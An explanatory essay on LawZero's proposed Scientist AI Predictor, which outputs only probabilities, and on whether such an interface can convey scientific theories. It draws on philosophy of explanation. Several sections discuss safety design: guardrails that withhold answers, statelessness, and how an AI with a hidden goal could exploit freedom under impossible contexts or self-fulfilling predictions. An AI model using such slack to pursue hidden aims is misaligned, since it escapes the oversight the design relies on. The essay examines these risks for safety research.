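# Communicating scientific theories through an AI that outputs only probabilities

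## What a probability-only interface is

A probability-only interface lets a user submit a statement to an AI system and returns only the probability that the statement is true, or a refusal. The best-developed design is the Predictor, the central part of a proposed system named Scientist AI. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio leads the work at LawZero, a Montreal nonprofit that aims to make AI safe by design. LawZero has published the design and a mathematical safety argument, and is still building the system.

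The restriction has a drawback for science. Suppose such a system has learned from its data why a drug relieves a symptom. Because it outputs only a number, it can confirm the right explanation for someone who already has it in mind, but it cannot explain the effect to someone who does not. People disagree about how much this matters. Some think the numbers are enough, as long as a person or another program proposes the theories. Others think science needs the theory itself. A third proposal is to let the system write theories, but only in a restricted formal language.

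### Queries and answers

A query to the system has two parts, a context x and a statement y. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, write the answer as Q(y | x), the probability of y given x. In a simple example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the input is "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05. The context here is empty. A user could add "a warm front reached Quebec the day before" as x, and would presumably get a higher probability.

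The statement has to be either true or false. "Hello!" and "Red is the best color" don't qualify, but "Yoshua prefers the color red over others" does. A question such as "Why will it rain?" has no truth value either, so a probability can't answer it. The user has to guess an answer first, such as "a low-pressure system will bring the rain", and submit that.

The user receives each probability with B binary digits, where the designers fix B in advance. The permitted values are the multiples of 1/2^B strictly between 0 and 1. With B = 8 there are 255 of them, and the Montreal forecast of 0.05 is rounded to 13/256, or about 0.051.

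The user does not always get a number. A layer of ordinary code, the scaffold, sits between the Predictor and the user. Before releasing an answer, it gets two more estimates from the Predictor: the probability of some harm if the answer is released, and the probability of the same harm if nothing is released. The designers choose which outcomes count as harm. If releasing the answer raises the log-odds of harm, the logarithm of p/(1 − p), by more than a set threshold, the user gets the symbol "noprediction" instead. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would yield at least five grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would and a 30% chance that releasing this figure leads to harm. The user sees only "noprediction", with no reason given.

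The Predictor is also stateless. Its output depends only on the current query, and it keeps no writable memory between queries. Someone who asks a hundred questions about a drug has to put anything established by earlier answers back into x each time. Bengio and colleagues count statelessness as a safety feature because it obstructs any strategy that would have to carry information from one answer to another. It also prevents the system from building up an account of something over the course of a conversation, as a human expert would.

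Scientist AI has a second part, the Explainer, which proposes statements for the Predictor to score. The full system can return those statements next to the probability as a trace of its reasoning, but a probability-only interface withholds them. This limits its use for research. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues acknowledge in *The Scientist AI* that an estimator (their name for the Predictor, which the 2025 papers call the inference machine) that provides only probabilities cannot generate hypotheses or interrogate explanations.

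### Theories, probabilities and bits

A theory is a compact description of how some part of the world works, from which many predictions follow. Newton's second law, force equals mass times acceleration, is a theory in this sense. A prediction is what a theory implies about a particular case. For example, Newton's second law predicts that a two-kilogram cart pushed with a steady force of ten newtons speeds up by five metres per second every second. A hypothesis is a candidate theory.

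A bit is the information in one answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely, such as a fair coin toss. An output with 2^B possible values can carry at most B bits, called its channel width. When B = 8, the Predictor releases either one of 255 numbers or a refusal symbol. That makes 256 possible outputs, so its answer can carry at most eight bits, while a page of plain text can carry thousands.

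Bits also measure how long a theory is, and through its length how plausible it is at the outset. The probability of a theory before the data come in is its prior. In the design that Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, set out, the prior falls exponentially with the number of bits that it takes to write the theory down. If each extra bit halves the prior, a theory of 10 bits starts out eight times as probable as one of 13 bits. The data then shift the balance. The posterior is the probability that a theory has after the update, and Bayes' rule gives it up to a constant:

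posterior of a theory ∝ prior of the theory × probability of the data if the theory is true

If the observations are sixteen times as probable under the longer theory, it ends up twice as probable as the shorter one. A theory's length depends on the language it is written in, and the 2025 proposal leaves the choice of language open.

Scientist AI's theories are mostly about causes. A causal graph is a diagram of variables with arrows from causes to their direct effects and no loops. For example, in "Rain → wet grass ← sprinkler", rain and the sprinkler each wet the grass, and neither affects the other.

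The ideal answer to an ordinary question is an average over the predictions of all theories, each weighted by its posterior probability, rather than the prediction of the best theory alone. The exception is a question that itself assumes a particular theory. Nobody can compute this average exactly. Even inferring rain from wet grass requires summing over snow, sleet, sprinklers and every other way grass can get wet. Bengio and colleagues therefore propose training a neural network to approximate the average directly.

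It is unclear what it means for the Predictor to have "learned" a theory, since the network need not contain any sentence that states it. LawZero argues that a network cannot predict accurately and with reasonable efficiency by memorizing facts, so it must have learned general principles. This argument has yet to be backed by measurements. If it is right, the network contains the theory, but users can get only probabilities out of it.

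### Why designers want narrow outputs

The reason for these limits is safety. Researchers call the actions open to a system its affordances. Fornasiere and colleagues give the example of a scale, which can only display weights, whereas a language model with internet access can send emails and run code. They treat affordances as one of three ingredients of agency, along with goal-directedness and intelligence, and the plan for Scientist AI is to keep the intelligence while reducing the other two. A system that can only report a number has few ways to act on the world. It cannot send anything to a third party, and because it writes no text, it cannot slip persuasion or a hidden instruction into an essay. If training succeeds, it also has no choice about which number to report, since each query has one correct answer. The idea of confining an AI to answering questions is older than LawZero,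 but few versions limit the output to as little as eight bits.

However, the limit applies to each answer separately. A program could repeatedly ask the Predictor what an agent would do to reach some goal, then carry out the answers. The 2025 proposal lists this as a way a user might turn the system into an agent. Even in the intended use, a single number may determine whether an action goes ahead. *AI Safety* (2026) describes an external scaffold that receives a goal, makes a plan and proposes actions, while the Predictor estimates the benefits and harms before anything consequential happens. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) therefore excludes deliberate misuse, and the safety of larger agentic systems built on the Predictor, from the safety case.

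### A drug, a protein and a symptom

The loss is easier to see in an example with three true-or-false variables: the patient takes the drug, the protein is active, and the symptom disappears. A theory has to specify which variables affect which. Each pair can have no arrow or an arrow in one direction or the other, so the three pairs allow 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 diagrams. Two of these form a cycle (drug → protein → symptom → drug, and its reverse), which a causal graph can't contain, so 25 remain.

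| Number of arrows | Number of graphs | An example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | Nothing affects anything else |
| 1 | 6 | drug → symptom, with the protein unconnected |
| 2 | 12 | drug → protein → symptom |
| 3 | 6 | drug → protein → symptom, plus a direct arrow drug → symptom |

A graph gives only the structure of a theory. A full causal model, as Bengio and colleagues define it, also has a rule for each variable that sets its value from its direct causes and some randomness. But the graph already includes most of what a biologist would call the mechanism.

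Identifying one of 25 equally likely graphs takes log₂ 25, or about 4.6 bits, so a single eight-bit answer is long enough to encode the right graph. But the system cannot use the answer as a code, because those eight bits have to be the probability of whatever statement the user submitted. The system therefore cannot send the theory directly because the user chooses the statement, not because the answer has too few bits.

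Now give the system some data. In the records of many patients, the protein was active in exactly those who took the drug. Of these patients 80% lost the symptom, against 20% of the others. Suppose also that the drug comes first in time, the protein second and the symptom last. The 2026 paper likewise forbids a cause to come later than its effect, and here the rule cuts the 25 graphs to eight. Leaving aside hidden causes outside the three variables, the records then leave next to no probability on any but three:

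- The chain: drug → protein → symptom. The drug works through the protein.
- The by-product: drug → protein and drug → symptom. The drug works some other way, and the protein merely goes along with it.
- Both routes: the chain plus a direct arrow from drug to symptom.

The records cannot distinguish between these three, because no patient had the drug without the active protein. Suppose that evidence from related drugs makes their posteriors 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

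### Outcome questions and theory questions

An outcome question is about what will happen. If x is "the patient takes the drug" and y is "the symptom disappears", all three graphs predict 0.8, so the answer is 0.8 (rounding aside). A doctor can use that number, but it doesn't show that a protein is involved.

A cleverer outcome question adds to the context that a second compound keeps the protein inactive. Now the graphs disagree. The chain predicts 0.2, the recovery rate of patients whose protein was inactive, and the by-product graph still predicts 0.8. For both routes together the records say little, so let the prediction be 0.5. The system averages:

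0.6 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.41

The user sees 0.41. A system that assigned probability 1 to a single theory, under which 41% of such patients recover, would return the same number.

A theory question is about the mechanism itself. If y is "the drug acts on the symptom only through the protein", the answer is 0.6, the posterior probability of the chain. If y is "the drug acts at least partly through the protein", the answer is 0.7. The user can also put the theory in the context. Given that the drug acts only through the protein and that the protein is inactive, the probability that the symptom disappears is 0.2. This answer doesn't average over possible mechanisms, because the context already specifies the chain.

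The design allows questions about theories. Bengio and colleagues treat each causal model as a true-or-false variable that is true when all the model's equations hold. Their basic query language covers ordinary statements, and they note that it can be extended to causal models. In LawZero's less formal account, causal claims such as "smoking increases the risk of lung cancer" already count as factual statements. Two differently written models can be equivalent and both true, so the probabilities of separately written theories need not add up to 1. They do in the drug example only because it treats the 25 graphs as mutually exclusive.

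Only the queries that mentioned the protein got informative answers here. A user who knows only about the drug and the symptom gets 0.8 and has no reason to ask further. Suppose the data also point to a fourth variable, a gut bacterium that converts the drug into its active form. A query that named the bacterium might get 0.95, but no query about the drug, the protein and the symptom will return its name. With three variables, a user can submit all 25 graphs one at a time and see which scores highest, but the interface doesn't supply the variables.

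## The case that probabilities are enough

The view that probabilities are enough depends on dividing the work. A biologist or an untrusted language model writes down candidate theories, and the Predictor scores them. The Predictor's inability to state a theory then matters little, because candidate theories are much easier to produce than reliable judgments about them. LawZero doesn't hold this view without qualification, since the full Scientist AI has a part that writes, but its papers and Bengio's earlier writing supply most of the arguments for it.

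### Decisions and experiments

In decision theory, the study of rational choice, a person choosing between options needs the probability of each possible outcome and a number for how good or bad that outcome would be. The best option has the highest sum of probability times value, and calculating this sum doesn't require an explanation. An AI that supplies only the probabilities leaves the values to people. This fits Bengio's view, in the Scientist AI talk *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, that the definition of right and wrong is a social choice.

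In the drug example, a patient who already uses the second compound, which keeps the protein inactive, has a 0.41 probability of recovery with the drug and, based on the patient records, 0.2 without it. The drug therefore adds 21 percentage points. A doctor who thinks its side effects are about as bad as a 10-point drop in the probability of recovery should prescribe it, and doesn't have to know which of the three causal graphs is right to make that decision.

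Researchers also have to decide which experiment to run next, and probabilities are enough for that too, once the candidate theories are on the table. Suppose the choice is between giving the drug to one more ordinary patient and giving it to a patient whose protein is inactive. For the ordinary patient all three graphs predict recovery with probability 0.8, so the result can't favour one graph over another. For the other patient they predict 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5. The expected gain in information about the mechanism is the uncertainty of the result, minus the uncertainty that would remain if the researcher knew the right graph:

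H(0.41) − [0.6 × H(0.2) + 0.3 × H(0.8) + 0.1 × H(0.5)] ≈ 0.98 − 0.75 = 0.23 bits

Here H(p) is the uncertainty, in bits, of an event with probability p. The Predictor can supply every number in the formula.

In their 2025 plan for Scientist AI, Bengio and colleagues propose automating the choice of experiments. A program picks an experiment, draws a theory from the posterior, and draws a result as if that theory were true. One network learns from many such examples to estimate information gain, and a second learns to propose experiments with high estimated gain. People then run the experiments. This method still needs a source of theories to compare, because a researcher who has never thought of the protein won't think of blocking it.

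### Averaging over theories

Suppose two theories remain after the data are in, with posteriors of 0.6 and 0.4. Someone proposes an action. Under the first theory it causes serious harm with probability 0.01, and under the second with probability 0.5. The average is

0.6 × 0.01 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.206

A safety check, or guardrail, could block any action whose estimated probability of harm exceeds 5%. A guardrail that used only the likelier theory would estimate the risk at 1% and allow the action, even though the other theory had a 40% chance of being right. One that used the average would estimate the risk at about 21% and block it.

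Ordinary training makes this mistake easy. Bengio and colleagues point out that when several explanations fit the data equally well, the usual training objectives don't reward a network for spreading probability among them, so it may settle on one. In *Towards a Cautious Scientist AI with Convergent Safety Bounds*, an essay from about early 2024, Bengio adds that the choice is usually implicit, so nobody can inspect the network to see which explanation it picked. The same reasoning applies to instructions. If a safety rule has two plausible readings and an action is dangerous under only one of them, a probability of harm averaged over both readings still reflects the danger.

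This is an argument for outputting probabilities rather than theories, as well as for careful training. A user who calculates the probability of harm from the system's leading theory gets 0.01, while one who asks the system for that probability gets 0.206, because the system's answer also takes the rival theory into account.

However, the average covers only the theories that the network has found. If training never found the second theory, the first gets all the weight and the estimate falls to 0.01, with no sign that anything is missing. Bengio considers this the serious danger. He worries much less about false theories that the network wrongly rates as plausible, since those mostly make it too cautious. The 2025 plan compares the search for theories to looking for all the world's mountains with only an altimeter. A searcher can guess from the terrain where the next peak might be but can't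 be sure of having found them all. Bengio's partial remedy is to make the system consider every theory in the scientific literature, so that it could miss only theories that people have missed too.

An average can also be too lenient. In the same essay, Bengio describes a stricter rule, under which the system rejects an action if *any* plausible theory predicts major harm. Suppose a theory with a posterior probability of 5% puts the probability of harm at 60%, and all the other theories put it at 1%. The average is just under 4%, so the action passes a 5% limit. The stricter rule rejects it, provided that a theory with a 5% chance of being right counts as plausible. But that rule can't be applied using the average alone, because it requires a list of theories and the prediction of each one.

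### Scoring theories that others propose

On this view, other people provide a list of theories. Since a theory is a statement, the Predictor can score it, as it did when it gave the chain 0.6. The proposer doesn't have to be reliable. Fornasiere and colleagues compare the arrangement to proof systems in computer science, where a powerful but untrusted prover supplies an argument and a weaker but trusted verifier checks it. For example, it takes some work to find two whole numbers greater than 1 whose product is 8,051. But once someone suggests 83 and 97, anyone can check the answer by multiplying them, even if they don't trust the person who suggested it.

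The comparison is slightly too favorable to the Predictor. Multiplication gives a definite answer, whereas a posterior of 0.6 is a neural network's estimate, and the arrangement is safe only if the scores keep bad proposals out. But it does allow theories from sources other than human scientists, and language models are an obvious one. Bengio and colleagues think these models may be well suited to generating hypotheses, because people often write about causes and reasons in the text the models learn from.

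Under the July 2026 design, an article that asserts a theory enters the training data as the fact that its authors asserted the theory. Whether the theory is true is a separate statement, which the Predictor has to judge from the evidence, so a submitted theory gains no credibility merely from being published. Bengio and colleagues therefore expect that the system could depart from the scientific consensus where direct observations favour a rival theory.

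Known theories may nevertheless start with more weight, because the prior favours short descriptions. Bengio observes that a theory already in the literature can be described briefly by citing it. Pointing to one item among a million takes about 20 bits, while writing the theory out in full might take hundreds. This helps the case that probabilities are enough in one way, since the theories that people can submit are the ones that start with the most weight. It helps less with discovery, because a new theory must overcome a lower prior that has nothing to do with how well it fits the data. That penalty is reasonable only if published theories are more likely to be true than unpublished ones of similar complexity.

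Scoring also requires the Predictor to interpret a theory as its proposer meant it. When a listener asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio named the risk that the meaning of an unobserved statement could drift from its ordinary meaning. He has arguments that this shouldn't happen but can't rule it out, and he suggests testing for it by comparing the system's interpretations with those of a normal language model. If the meaning did drift, a user might receive an accurate probability for a different theory from the one proposed.

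### One correct answer per query

Two accurate written explanations of the same thing, such as how a drug works, may differ in what they emphasize and leave out, so an AI with its own aims could choose the one that served those aims. It would not have that choice when giving a probability if only one value is correct.

In the 2025 plan, Bengio and colleagues want a training objective with a single best solution, in which the answer to every query is its posterior probability. The July 2026 paper makes this a formal requirement. Its objective J measures error, and must be zero if the Predictor matches the posterior on every query and positive otherwise. A hidden goal could then influence an answer only by making it wrong, and training penalizes wrong answers.

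There is an exception. The probability q of y given x has to satisfy

P(x and y) = q × P(x)

The answer q must satisfy P(x and y) = q × P(x). If P(x) is 0.5 and P(x and y) is 0.2, then q must be 0.4. But if x is impossible, both probabilities are zero and any q satisfies the equation. A user could cause this by submitting a context in which the protein is both active and inactive. All 255 values of an eight-bit answer are then equally correct, and the system's free choice, the number of bits by which it can vary its output while still meeting every requirement, rises from zero to almost eight.

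Bengio and colleagues worry that a hidden process could use this freedom to influence events, and propose that a guardrail reject any query whose context has effectively zero probability. Such contexts need not be obvious contradictions. For example, one of the plan's own safety measures is to ask what would happen if the AI's answer had no effect on the world, perhaps because someone deleted it immediately. That query falls under the exception if its assumption conflicts with the training data.

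Self-fulfilling predictions cause a different problem. Suppose a user asks whether a bank will fail this week. If the system announces 0.9, customers may rush to withdraw their money and make 0.9 about right. If it announces 0.05, they may stay calm and make 0.05 about right. Bengio and colleagues give the Predictor a question with one correct answer by including the announcement in it, as in "How probable is failure if the system announces 0.9?" The scaffold then has to choose between the self-consistent announcements using explicit rules that people can audit, such as preferring the less harmful one. Most questions about scientific theories don't have this problem, since announcing that a drug probably works through a protein doesn't change how it works.

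The correct answer is also unique only for a given prior and dataset. Two teams that write theories in different languages will start from different priors and may get different correct answers to the same query. Even when the prior and data are fixed, the unique answer comes from the ideal posterior, which a trained network only approximates. Many networks can have the same total error, with the mistakes in different places, so a target that permits no choice of answer does not by itself show that a real network makes no choice. The July paper therefore needs a further argument that very few of these networks would make the coordinated mistakes required to cause serious harm.

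### How the Explainer and the Predictor work together

LawZero's 2026 design includes its own untrusted proposer of hypotheses, the Explainer, so it doesn't rely entirely on outsiders for them. The query about the drug and the inactive protein can show how Bengio and colleagues intend the two parts to work.

1. The user submits the context x, "the patient takes the drug while a second compound keeps the protein inactive", and the statement y, "the symptom disappears".
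2. The Predictor can answer immediately. The paper calls this "system 1", the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Such answers can be incoherent, especially on unfamiliar questions.
3. In the slower "system 2" mode, the Explainer first proposes a few latent statements, which are statements whose truth nobody has observed. Here it might propose "the drug acts only through the protein". If it proposes several, it can add a graph of how they depend on one another, which breaks their joint probability into simpler pieces.
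4. The Predictor gives the latent statement a probability of 0.6. The system then draws a truth value at random with that probability, so it comes out true about six times in ten.
5. The Predictor answers the original question again, taking the drawn value as given. The answer is 0.2 if the statement is true and 0.725 if it is false.
6. The system repeats the process, possibly with other latent statements, and averages the results.

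Over many draws, the average approaches 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.725 = 0.41, the same figure as before. With only ten draws, seven of which came out true, it would be about 0.36. The method is worth using when the immediate answer would have been worse than this estimate. The paper's example is a mathematical conjecture, where a good proof sketch can justify much more confidence than a first impression.

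During training, the Explainer also proposes latent statements that might account for a piece of data, and the Predictor learns by assigning probabilities to them. If the data record that somebody made a claim, the proposals must include the statement that the claim is true. This trains the Predictor to assign probabilities to theories that appear in its data only as somebody's opinion.

The explanation trace, a set of proposed statements that the full system can return with its number, may be the most valuable part for users. Someone who knew only about the drug and the symptom might see the protein mentioned there, or the gut bacterium that none of their queries would have revealed. But the machine chooses these statements, so showing them departs from the strictest form of the probability-only interface. The safety theorem in the July paper covers only numbers and refusals, not traces.

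Someone who wanted to keep the strict interface could run the Explainer internally and discard its statements. The probabilities would be just as accurate, but users would again have to find their hypotheses elsewhere.

### From world model to Explainer

Theories were more prominent in early versions of Scientist AI. In an essay from about early 2024, Bengio imagined hypotheses as computer programs, weighted by their posterior probabilities, and compared the training to producing a good scientist that "spits out scientific papers". In three later descriptions, the theories become increasingly implicit in the network.

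| Version | Part that writes | Part that gives probabilities | Where the theories are |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 plan | World model | Inference machine | Written out, and used to train the inference machine |
| February 2026 overview | Generator | Estimator | Implicit in the estimator; the generator draws out fragments |
| July 2026 paper | Explainer | Predictor | In the mathematical target; the Explainer writes individual statements |

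In the 2025 plan, a world model generates causal theories, or pieces of them, to explain the data. Simulations based on these theories provide training examples for the inference machine. Bengio and colleagues illustrate the advantage with Go, whose rules fit on a page of code. Strong play takes a large neural network, but that network can learn from as many simulated games as the rules can generate. Under this plan, a scientist who wanted to see a theory could in principle have read the world model's output.

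By February 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues were describing a different order, in which a neutral estimator learns directly from the data and a generator makes causal claims about whatever is relevant to a question. Their interaction makes explicit some of the causal knowledge that was implicit in the estimator. The generator can be creative, and even misleading, because its proposals must pass the estimator's check.

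Bengio and colleagues renamed the two parts in their July 2026 paper and made the Predictor the subject of their safety argument. The ideal posterior in the paper still covers complete causal models of the world, but no part of the system has to write one down. They describe the Explainer as "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". Its statements are meant to make the probabilities more accurate, and statements that do this well need not form a theory a scientist could use. LawZero describes the Explainer more ambitiously in its account for general readers, likening it to a scientist proposing a theory.

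### What LawZero has built

Almost all of this is still a design. The July 2026 paper lists requirements for converting raw text into training data but gives no finished algorithm. It assumes that training brings the Predictor close to the posterior on the queries users will submit, and it leaves testing its assumptions about language to future work.

Before LawZero existed, researchers had trained neural networks to sample causal models in proportion to their posterior probabilities. This is roughly what the 2025 plan requires of its world model, and it is the closest thing to a working part of the plan. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that these methods had handled only short theories in particular domains, with networks much smaller than those of leading AI systems.

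In February 2026, Fornasiere and colleagues described the work as underway, with tests of each component at increasing scale. Be Giant's *How to keep AI in check?*, a magazine feature from November 10, 2026, still describes the system as under construction. It also reports that Bengio launched LawZero in June 2025 with $40 million from philanthropic backers. In late November, LawZero's research page listed no results from a working Predictor or Explainer. The experimental paper listed there tests whether existing language models can detect tampering with their internal activity. The page also omits the July 2026 paper, so it may be out of date.

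The finished Predictor is supposed to start from a randomly initialized network, to keep out the human goals that language models may pick up from text. Bengio and colleagues suggest that researchers could also further train an existing language model with the Scientist AI objective and the converted data, and see whether it becomes safer and reasons more accurately. This experiment might provide evidence sooner than the finished Predictor would.

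## The case that science needs the theory itself

Even if LawZero finishes the Predictor and it turns out to be perfectly accurate, some philosophers and scientists would say that it leaves out what science is for. The physicist David Deutsch shows why with a thought experiment in "The Theory of Everything", the opening chapter of his book *The Fabric of Reality* (1997).

### Deutsch's oracle

In one thought experiment, an extraterrestrial gives humanity an "oracle", a machine that correctly predicts the outcome of any possible experiment but explains nothing. In a sense the oracle contains all the knowledge needed to build an interstellar spaceship. But it only responds to descriptions of experiments, so engineers have to supply a design and a planned test flight. If it predicts that the ship will explode on takeoff, they learn that the design is bad but not what to change. To fix it, they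 have to work out what might cause an explosion, which requires understanding how the ship works.

Likewise, a physicist who already has a theory and a way to test it can ask the oracle for the result and save the cost of a particle accelerator. But the physicist still has to come up with the theory and the test. Deutsch concludes that the oracle would replace experiments, not theories. He adds that people already have such an oracle, the physical world, which gives the result of any experiment that someone carries out. The alien machine would often be cheaper and safer to consult, but not always, because describing some experiments precisely enough would take more work than doing them.

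LawZero's researchers accept much of this. Fornasiere and colleagues write that an estimator on its own also can't combine findings into a single account, generate insightful questions or identify meaningless ones. This is why their design adds the Explainer.

### What users would lose

Most obviously, users never receive a hypothesis they haven't thought of. Nineteenth-century astronomers knew that the point where Mercury comes closest to the Sun shifts slightly faster than Newton's theory predicts. A Predictor that had somehow learned general relativity from their data would have forecast the shift correctly, but astronomers couldn't have learned from its forecasts of Mercury's position that the cause is mass curving space and time. To get a probability for that idea, an astronomer would have had to write it down first, decades before Einstein did.

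Users also have to know which questions are worth asking. Deutsch gives the example of the theory that eating a kilogram of grass cures the common cold. Anyone could test it, but nobody bothers, because it doesn't explain how the grass would work. There are infinitely many theories like this (900 grams of grass, a kilogram of clover), so even a free and instant oracle couldn't test them all. Scientists use explanations to pick the few worth testing. Explanations also suggest follow-up questions. A forecast strong wind may be caused by a nearby area of high pressure or a distant hurricane, and someone who knows it is a hurricane will take more precautions.

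Probabilities alone also don't show how facts that look separate are connected. A stone dropped near the ground accelerates at 9.8 metres per second every second. The Moon is about 60 times as far from the Earth's centre as the stone is. If gravity weakens with the square of the distance, the Moon should accelerate toward the Earth at 9.8/60², or about 0.0027 metres per second every second, and it does. Newton's theory explains both with one law. A user who asked about the stone and the Moon separately would get two probabilities close to 1 but wouldn't learn that the two cases are related.

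Without the theory, scientists also find it harder to carry a result into a new setting. Krenn, Pollice and colleagues (2022), in *On scientific understanding with artificial intelligence*, imagine that someone discovers the best material so far for storing energy. It might revolutionize batteries, but chemists would gain understanding only if they could use the underlying principles elsewhere without a computer. The Predictor makes up for more of this loss than of the others, since a chemist can ask it about a related material. But each material takes another query, while a chemist who knew the principle could rule out whole families of materials at once.

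Finally, a theory helps people find out what went wrong when a prediction fails. Deutsch (2016), in *The logic of experimental tests, particularly of Everettian quantum theory*, points out that every prediction also depends on assumptions about the apparatus, and that a failed prediction doesn't show which assumption is at fault. In 2011 physicists timed neutrinos that seemed to travel faster than light. Either relativity or something in the experiment was wrong, and the cause turned out to be a badly attached optical cable. An oracle for experiments could have predicted that a second run with the same equipment would give the same strange result, but it wouldn't have identified the cable as the cause.

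### What counts as an explanation

How much of an explanation a list of probabilities could supply depends on what an explanation is. Hempel and Oppenheim (1948), in *Studies in the Logic of Explanation*, treat it as a deduction whose conclusion describes the event being explained. The premises must be true and testable, and must include at least one general law that the deduction needs. For example, when someone plunges a mercury thermometer into hot water, the mercury drops briefly before it rises. The laws are that glass and mercury both expand when heated, that mercury expands much more, and that glass conducts heat slowly. It follows that the glass tube expands first and makes more room for the mercury, so the mercury's level falls until the heat reaches it.

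Hempel and Oppenheim hold that explanation and prediction have the same logical form. The same deduction is a prediction if someone makes it before the event and an explanation if they make it afterwards. This doesn't favor the Predictor, because explanation and prediction share the whole deduction, and the Predictor returns only a probability for the conclusion. A user who submits "the mercury will drop before it rises" gets a number near 1 but none of the premises.

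A deduction from laws isn't always an explanation. When the sun is 45 degrees above the horizon, a ten-metre flagpole casts a ten-metre shadow. Using the laws of light, one can deduce the shadow's length from the pole's height, or the pole's height from the shadow's length. But the shadow doesn't explain why the pole is ten metres tall. The Predictor would give a probability near 1 to each length given the other, so these two probabilities don't show which fact explains the other.

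In *Explanatory Unification and the Causal Structure of the World*, Kitcher keeps the deductions but judges them as a set. He argues that science explains by deriving as many facts as possible from as few patterns of argument as possible, so that people have to accept fewer facts without a reason. He can therefore reject the deduction of a flagpole's height from its shadow. The sizes of flagpoles, mountains and stars already follow from how each formed and later changed, so deducing sizes from shadows would add a second pattern without any new conclusions. Kitcher's account is the hardest one for a probability-only interface to satisfy, because unification is a relation between derivations, and the interface doesn't output any.

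By contrast, the Predictor could almost completely satisfy an account once proposed by the philosopher Wesley Salmon, which treats an explanation as a set of probabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* illustrates it with a patient who recovers quickly from a strep infection. The explanation consists of the overall probability of quick recovery, the probability for each group when patients are divided by every factor that changes it, and the group this patient belongs to. If the only relevant factors are whether the patient took penicillin and whether the strain is resistant to it, five queries are enough to get the overall probability and those for the four combinations, but the user still has to know that these are the relevant factors.

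Salmon later abandoned this account, and one reason to do so is that different causes can produce the same probabilities. Suppose stress causes poor sleep, which causes headaches. Once a doctor knows how badly someone sleeps, information about stress doesn't help predict headaches. But the same would be true if poor sleep caused both the stress and the headaches. Only in the first case would reducing stress prevent headaches.

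Questions about what would happen if someone intervened can distinguish these cases, and they are central to a third account. For Woodward (1997), an explanation shows how the outcome would change if the conditions were different. Consider a long straight wire with electric charge spread evenly along it. The strength of the electric field around it is

E = λ / (2π ε₀ r)

where λ is the charge per metre, r is the distance from the wire and ε₀ is a constant. Doubling the charge doubles the field, and moving twice as far away halves it. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Approaches to Scientific Explanation* (2023) notes, the law behind this formula, Coulomb's law, also gives the field for a wire that someone has bent into a loop. The wire's color plays no part in the explanation because repainting the wire wouldn't change the field.

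The Predictor could answer such what-if questions one at a time if it had learned about causes as well as correlations. It could even settle the flagpole case, by predicting that cutting two metres off the pole would shorten the shadow, but that shortening the shadow with an extra lamp would not change the pole. So on Woodward's account, a list of probabilities can contain a large part of an explanation. But the list lacks the generalization that produces the answers, such as Coulomb's law, and any indication of how far that generalization holds. For example, a spring's pull is proportional to how far it is stretched only up to a limit, and a user who had asked only about small stretches would not learn of that limit from the answers.

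Deutsch asks for more than Woodward does. He argues that even a formula that gives every planet's position provides no more understanding than the astronomical records it summarizes. General relativity explains the orbits because it describes the curved space and time that produce them. If Deutsch is right, users could recover a perfect formula from the Predictor's answers and still lack the explanation they wanted.

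### Understanding without calculation

Krenn and colleagues use a more practical standard from the philosophers Henk de Regt and Dennis Dieks. People can understand a phenomenon if there is an intelligible theory of it. A theory is intelligible to scientists if they can recognize its characteristic consequences qualitatively, without exact calculations. For example, someone who thinks of a gas as a crowd of moving molecules can work out that heating a sealed container will raise the pressure, because the molecules will hit the walls harder and more often. A user of the Predictor could learn the same fact, and then ask about cooling or squeezing the container. But by this standard the user doesn't understand gases until they can answer such questions without the machine.

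The machine might understand more than its users. Krenn and colleagues propose that a machine has gained understanding if it can either recognize a theory's characteristic consequences without exact computation and use them in a new context, or transfer its understanding to a human expert. They turn the second condition into a test in which a teacher, human or machine, explains a theory to a student, and a referee then questions each of them separately. If the referee can't distinguish the quality of their explanations, the teacher has understood the theory. A probability-only system can't take this test because it can't teach. It might still understand the theory by meeting the first condition, but its users would have to gain their understanding some other way.

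The paper also describes three ways computers can contribute to understanding. They can act as a microscope that reveals facts that experiments can't reach, as a source of inspiration, or as an agent that understands something new by itself. By 2022, Krenn and colleagues had found no example of such an agent in the literature or in the accounts they collected from dozens of scientists.

The Predictor would work well as a microscope but poorly as a source of inspiration. In one of the paper's cases, chemists were using computers to look for stable forms of ammonia (NH₃) under high pressure. They expected a dense packing of ammonia molecules, but the computation found alternating layers of NH₂ and NH₄. The chemists recognized this as spontaneous ionization, a process familiar from the chemistry of acids and bases, and it has since become a general principle that they can apply without a simulation.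 If the computer had output only probabilities, a chemist would have had to think of the layers before asking about them. A surprising probability can also inspire people, but only when someone has thought to ask the relevant question.

### The instrumentalist reply

Instrumentalists hold that a theory is only a tool for making predictions. On this view, theories are merely a convenience if we have a good enough predictor. Salmon (1978), in *Why Ask, "Why?"?*, quotes the statistician Karl Pearson, who wrote in 1911 that nobody believed any longer that science explains anything, and called science "a shorthand description". Salmon disagrees, pointing out that long before Newton, sailors knew that the tides follow the Moon and rightly thought that they didn't understand why. An instrumentalist can reply that a sailor with accurate tide tables can enter harbour just as safely without understanding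 the tides.

*A Moonshot for AI Oracles in the Sciences* (Kaiser, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes scientists who already accept an AI system as a black box and use it to find facts. Its main example is AlphaFold 2, which predicts protein structures with superhuman accuracy but doesn't directly produce a theory of how proteins fold. A drug designer who needs a protein's shape may not care how it folded. Kaiser and colleagues want a more ambitious machine, one that outputs a mathematical theory, though its inner workings may stay opaque.

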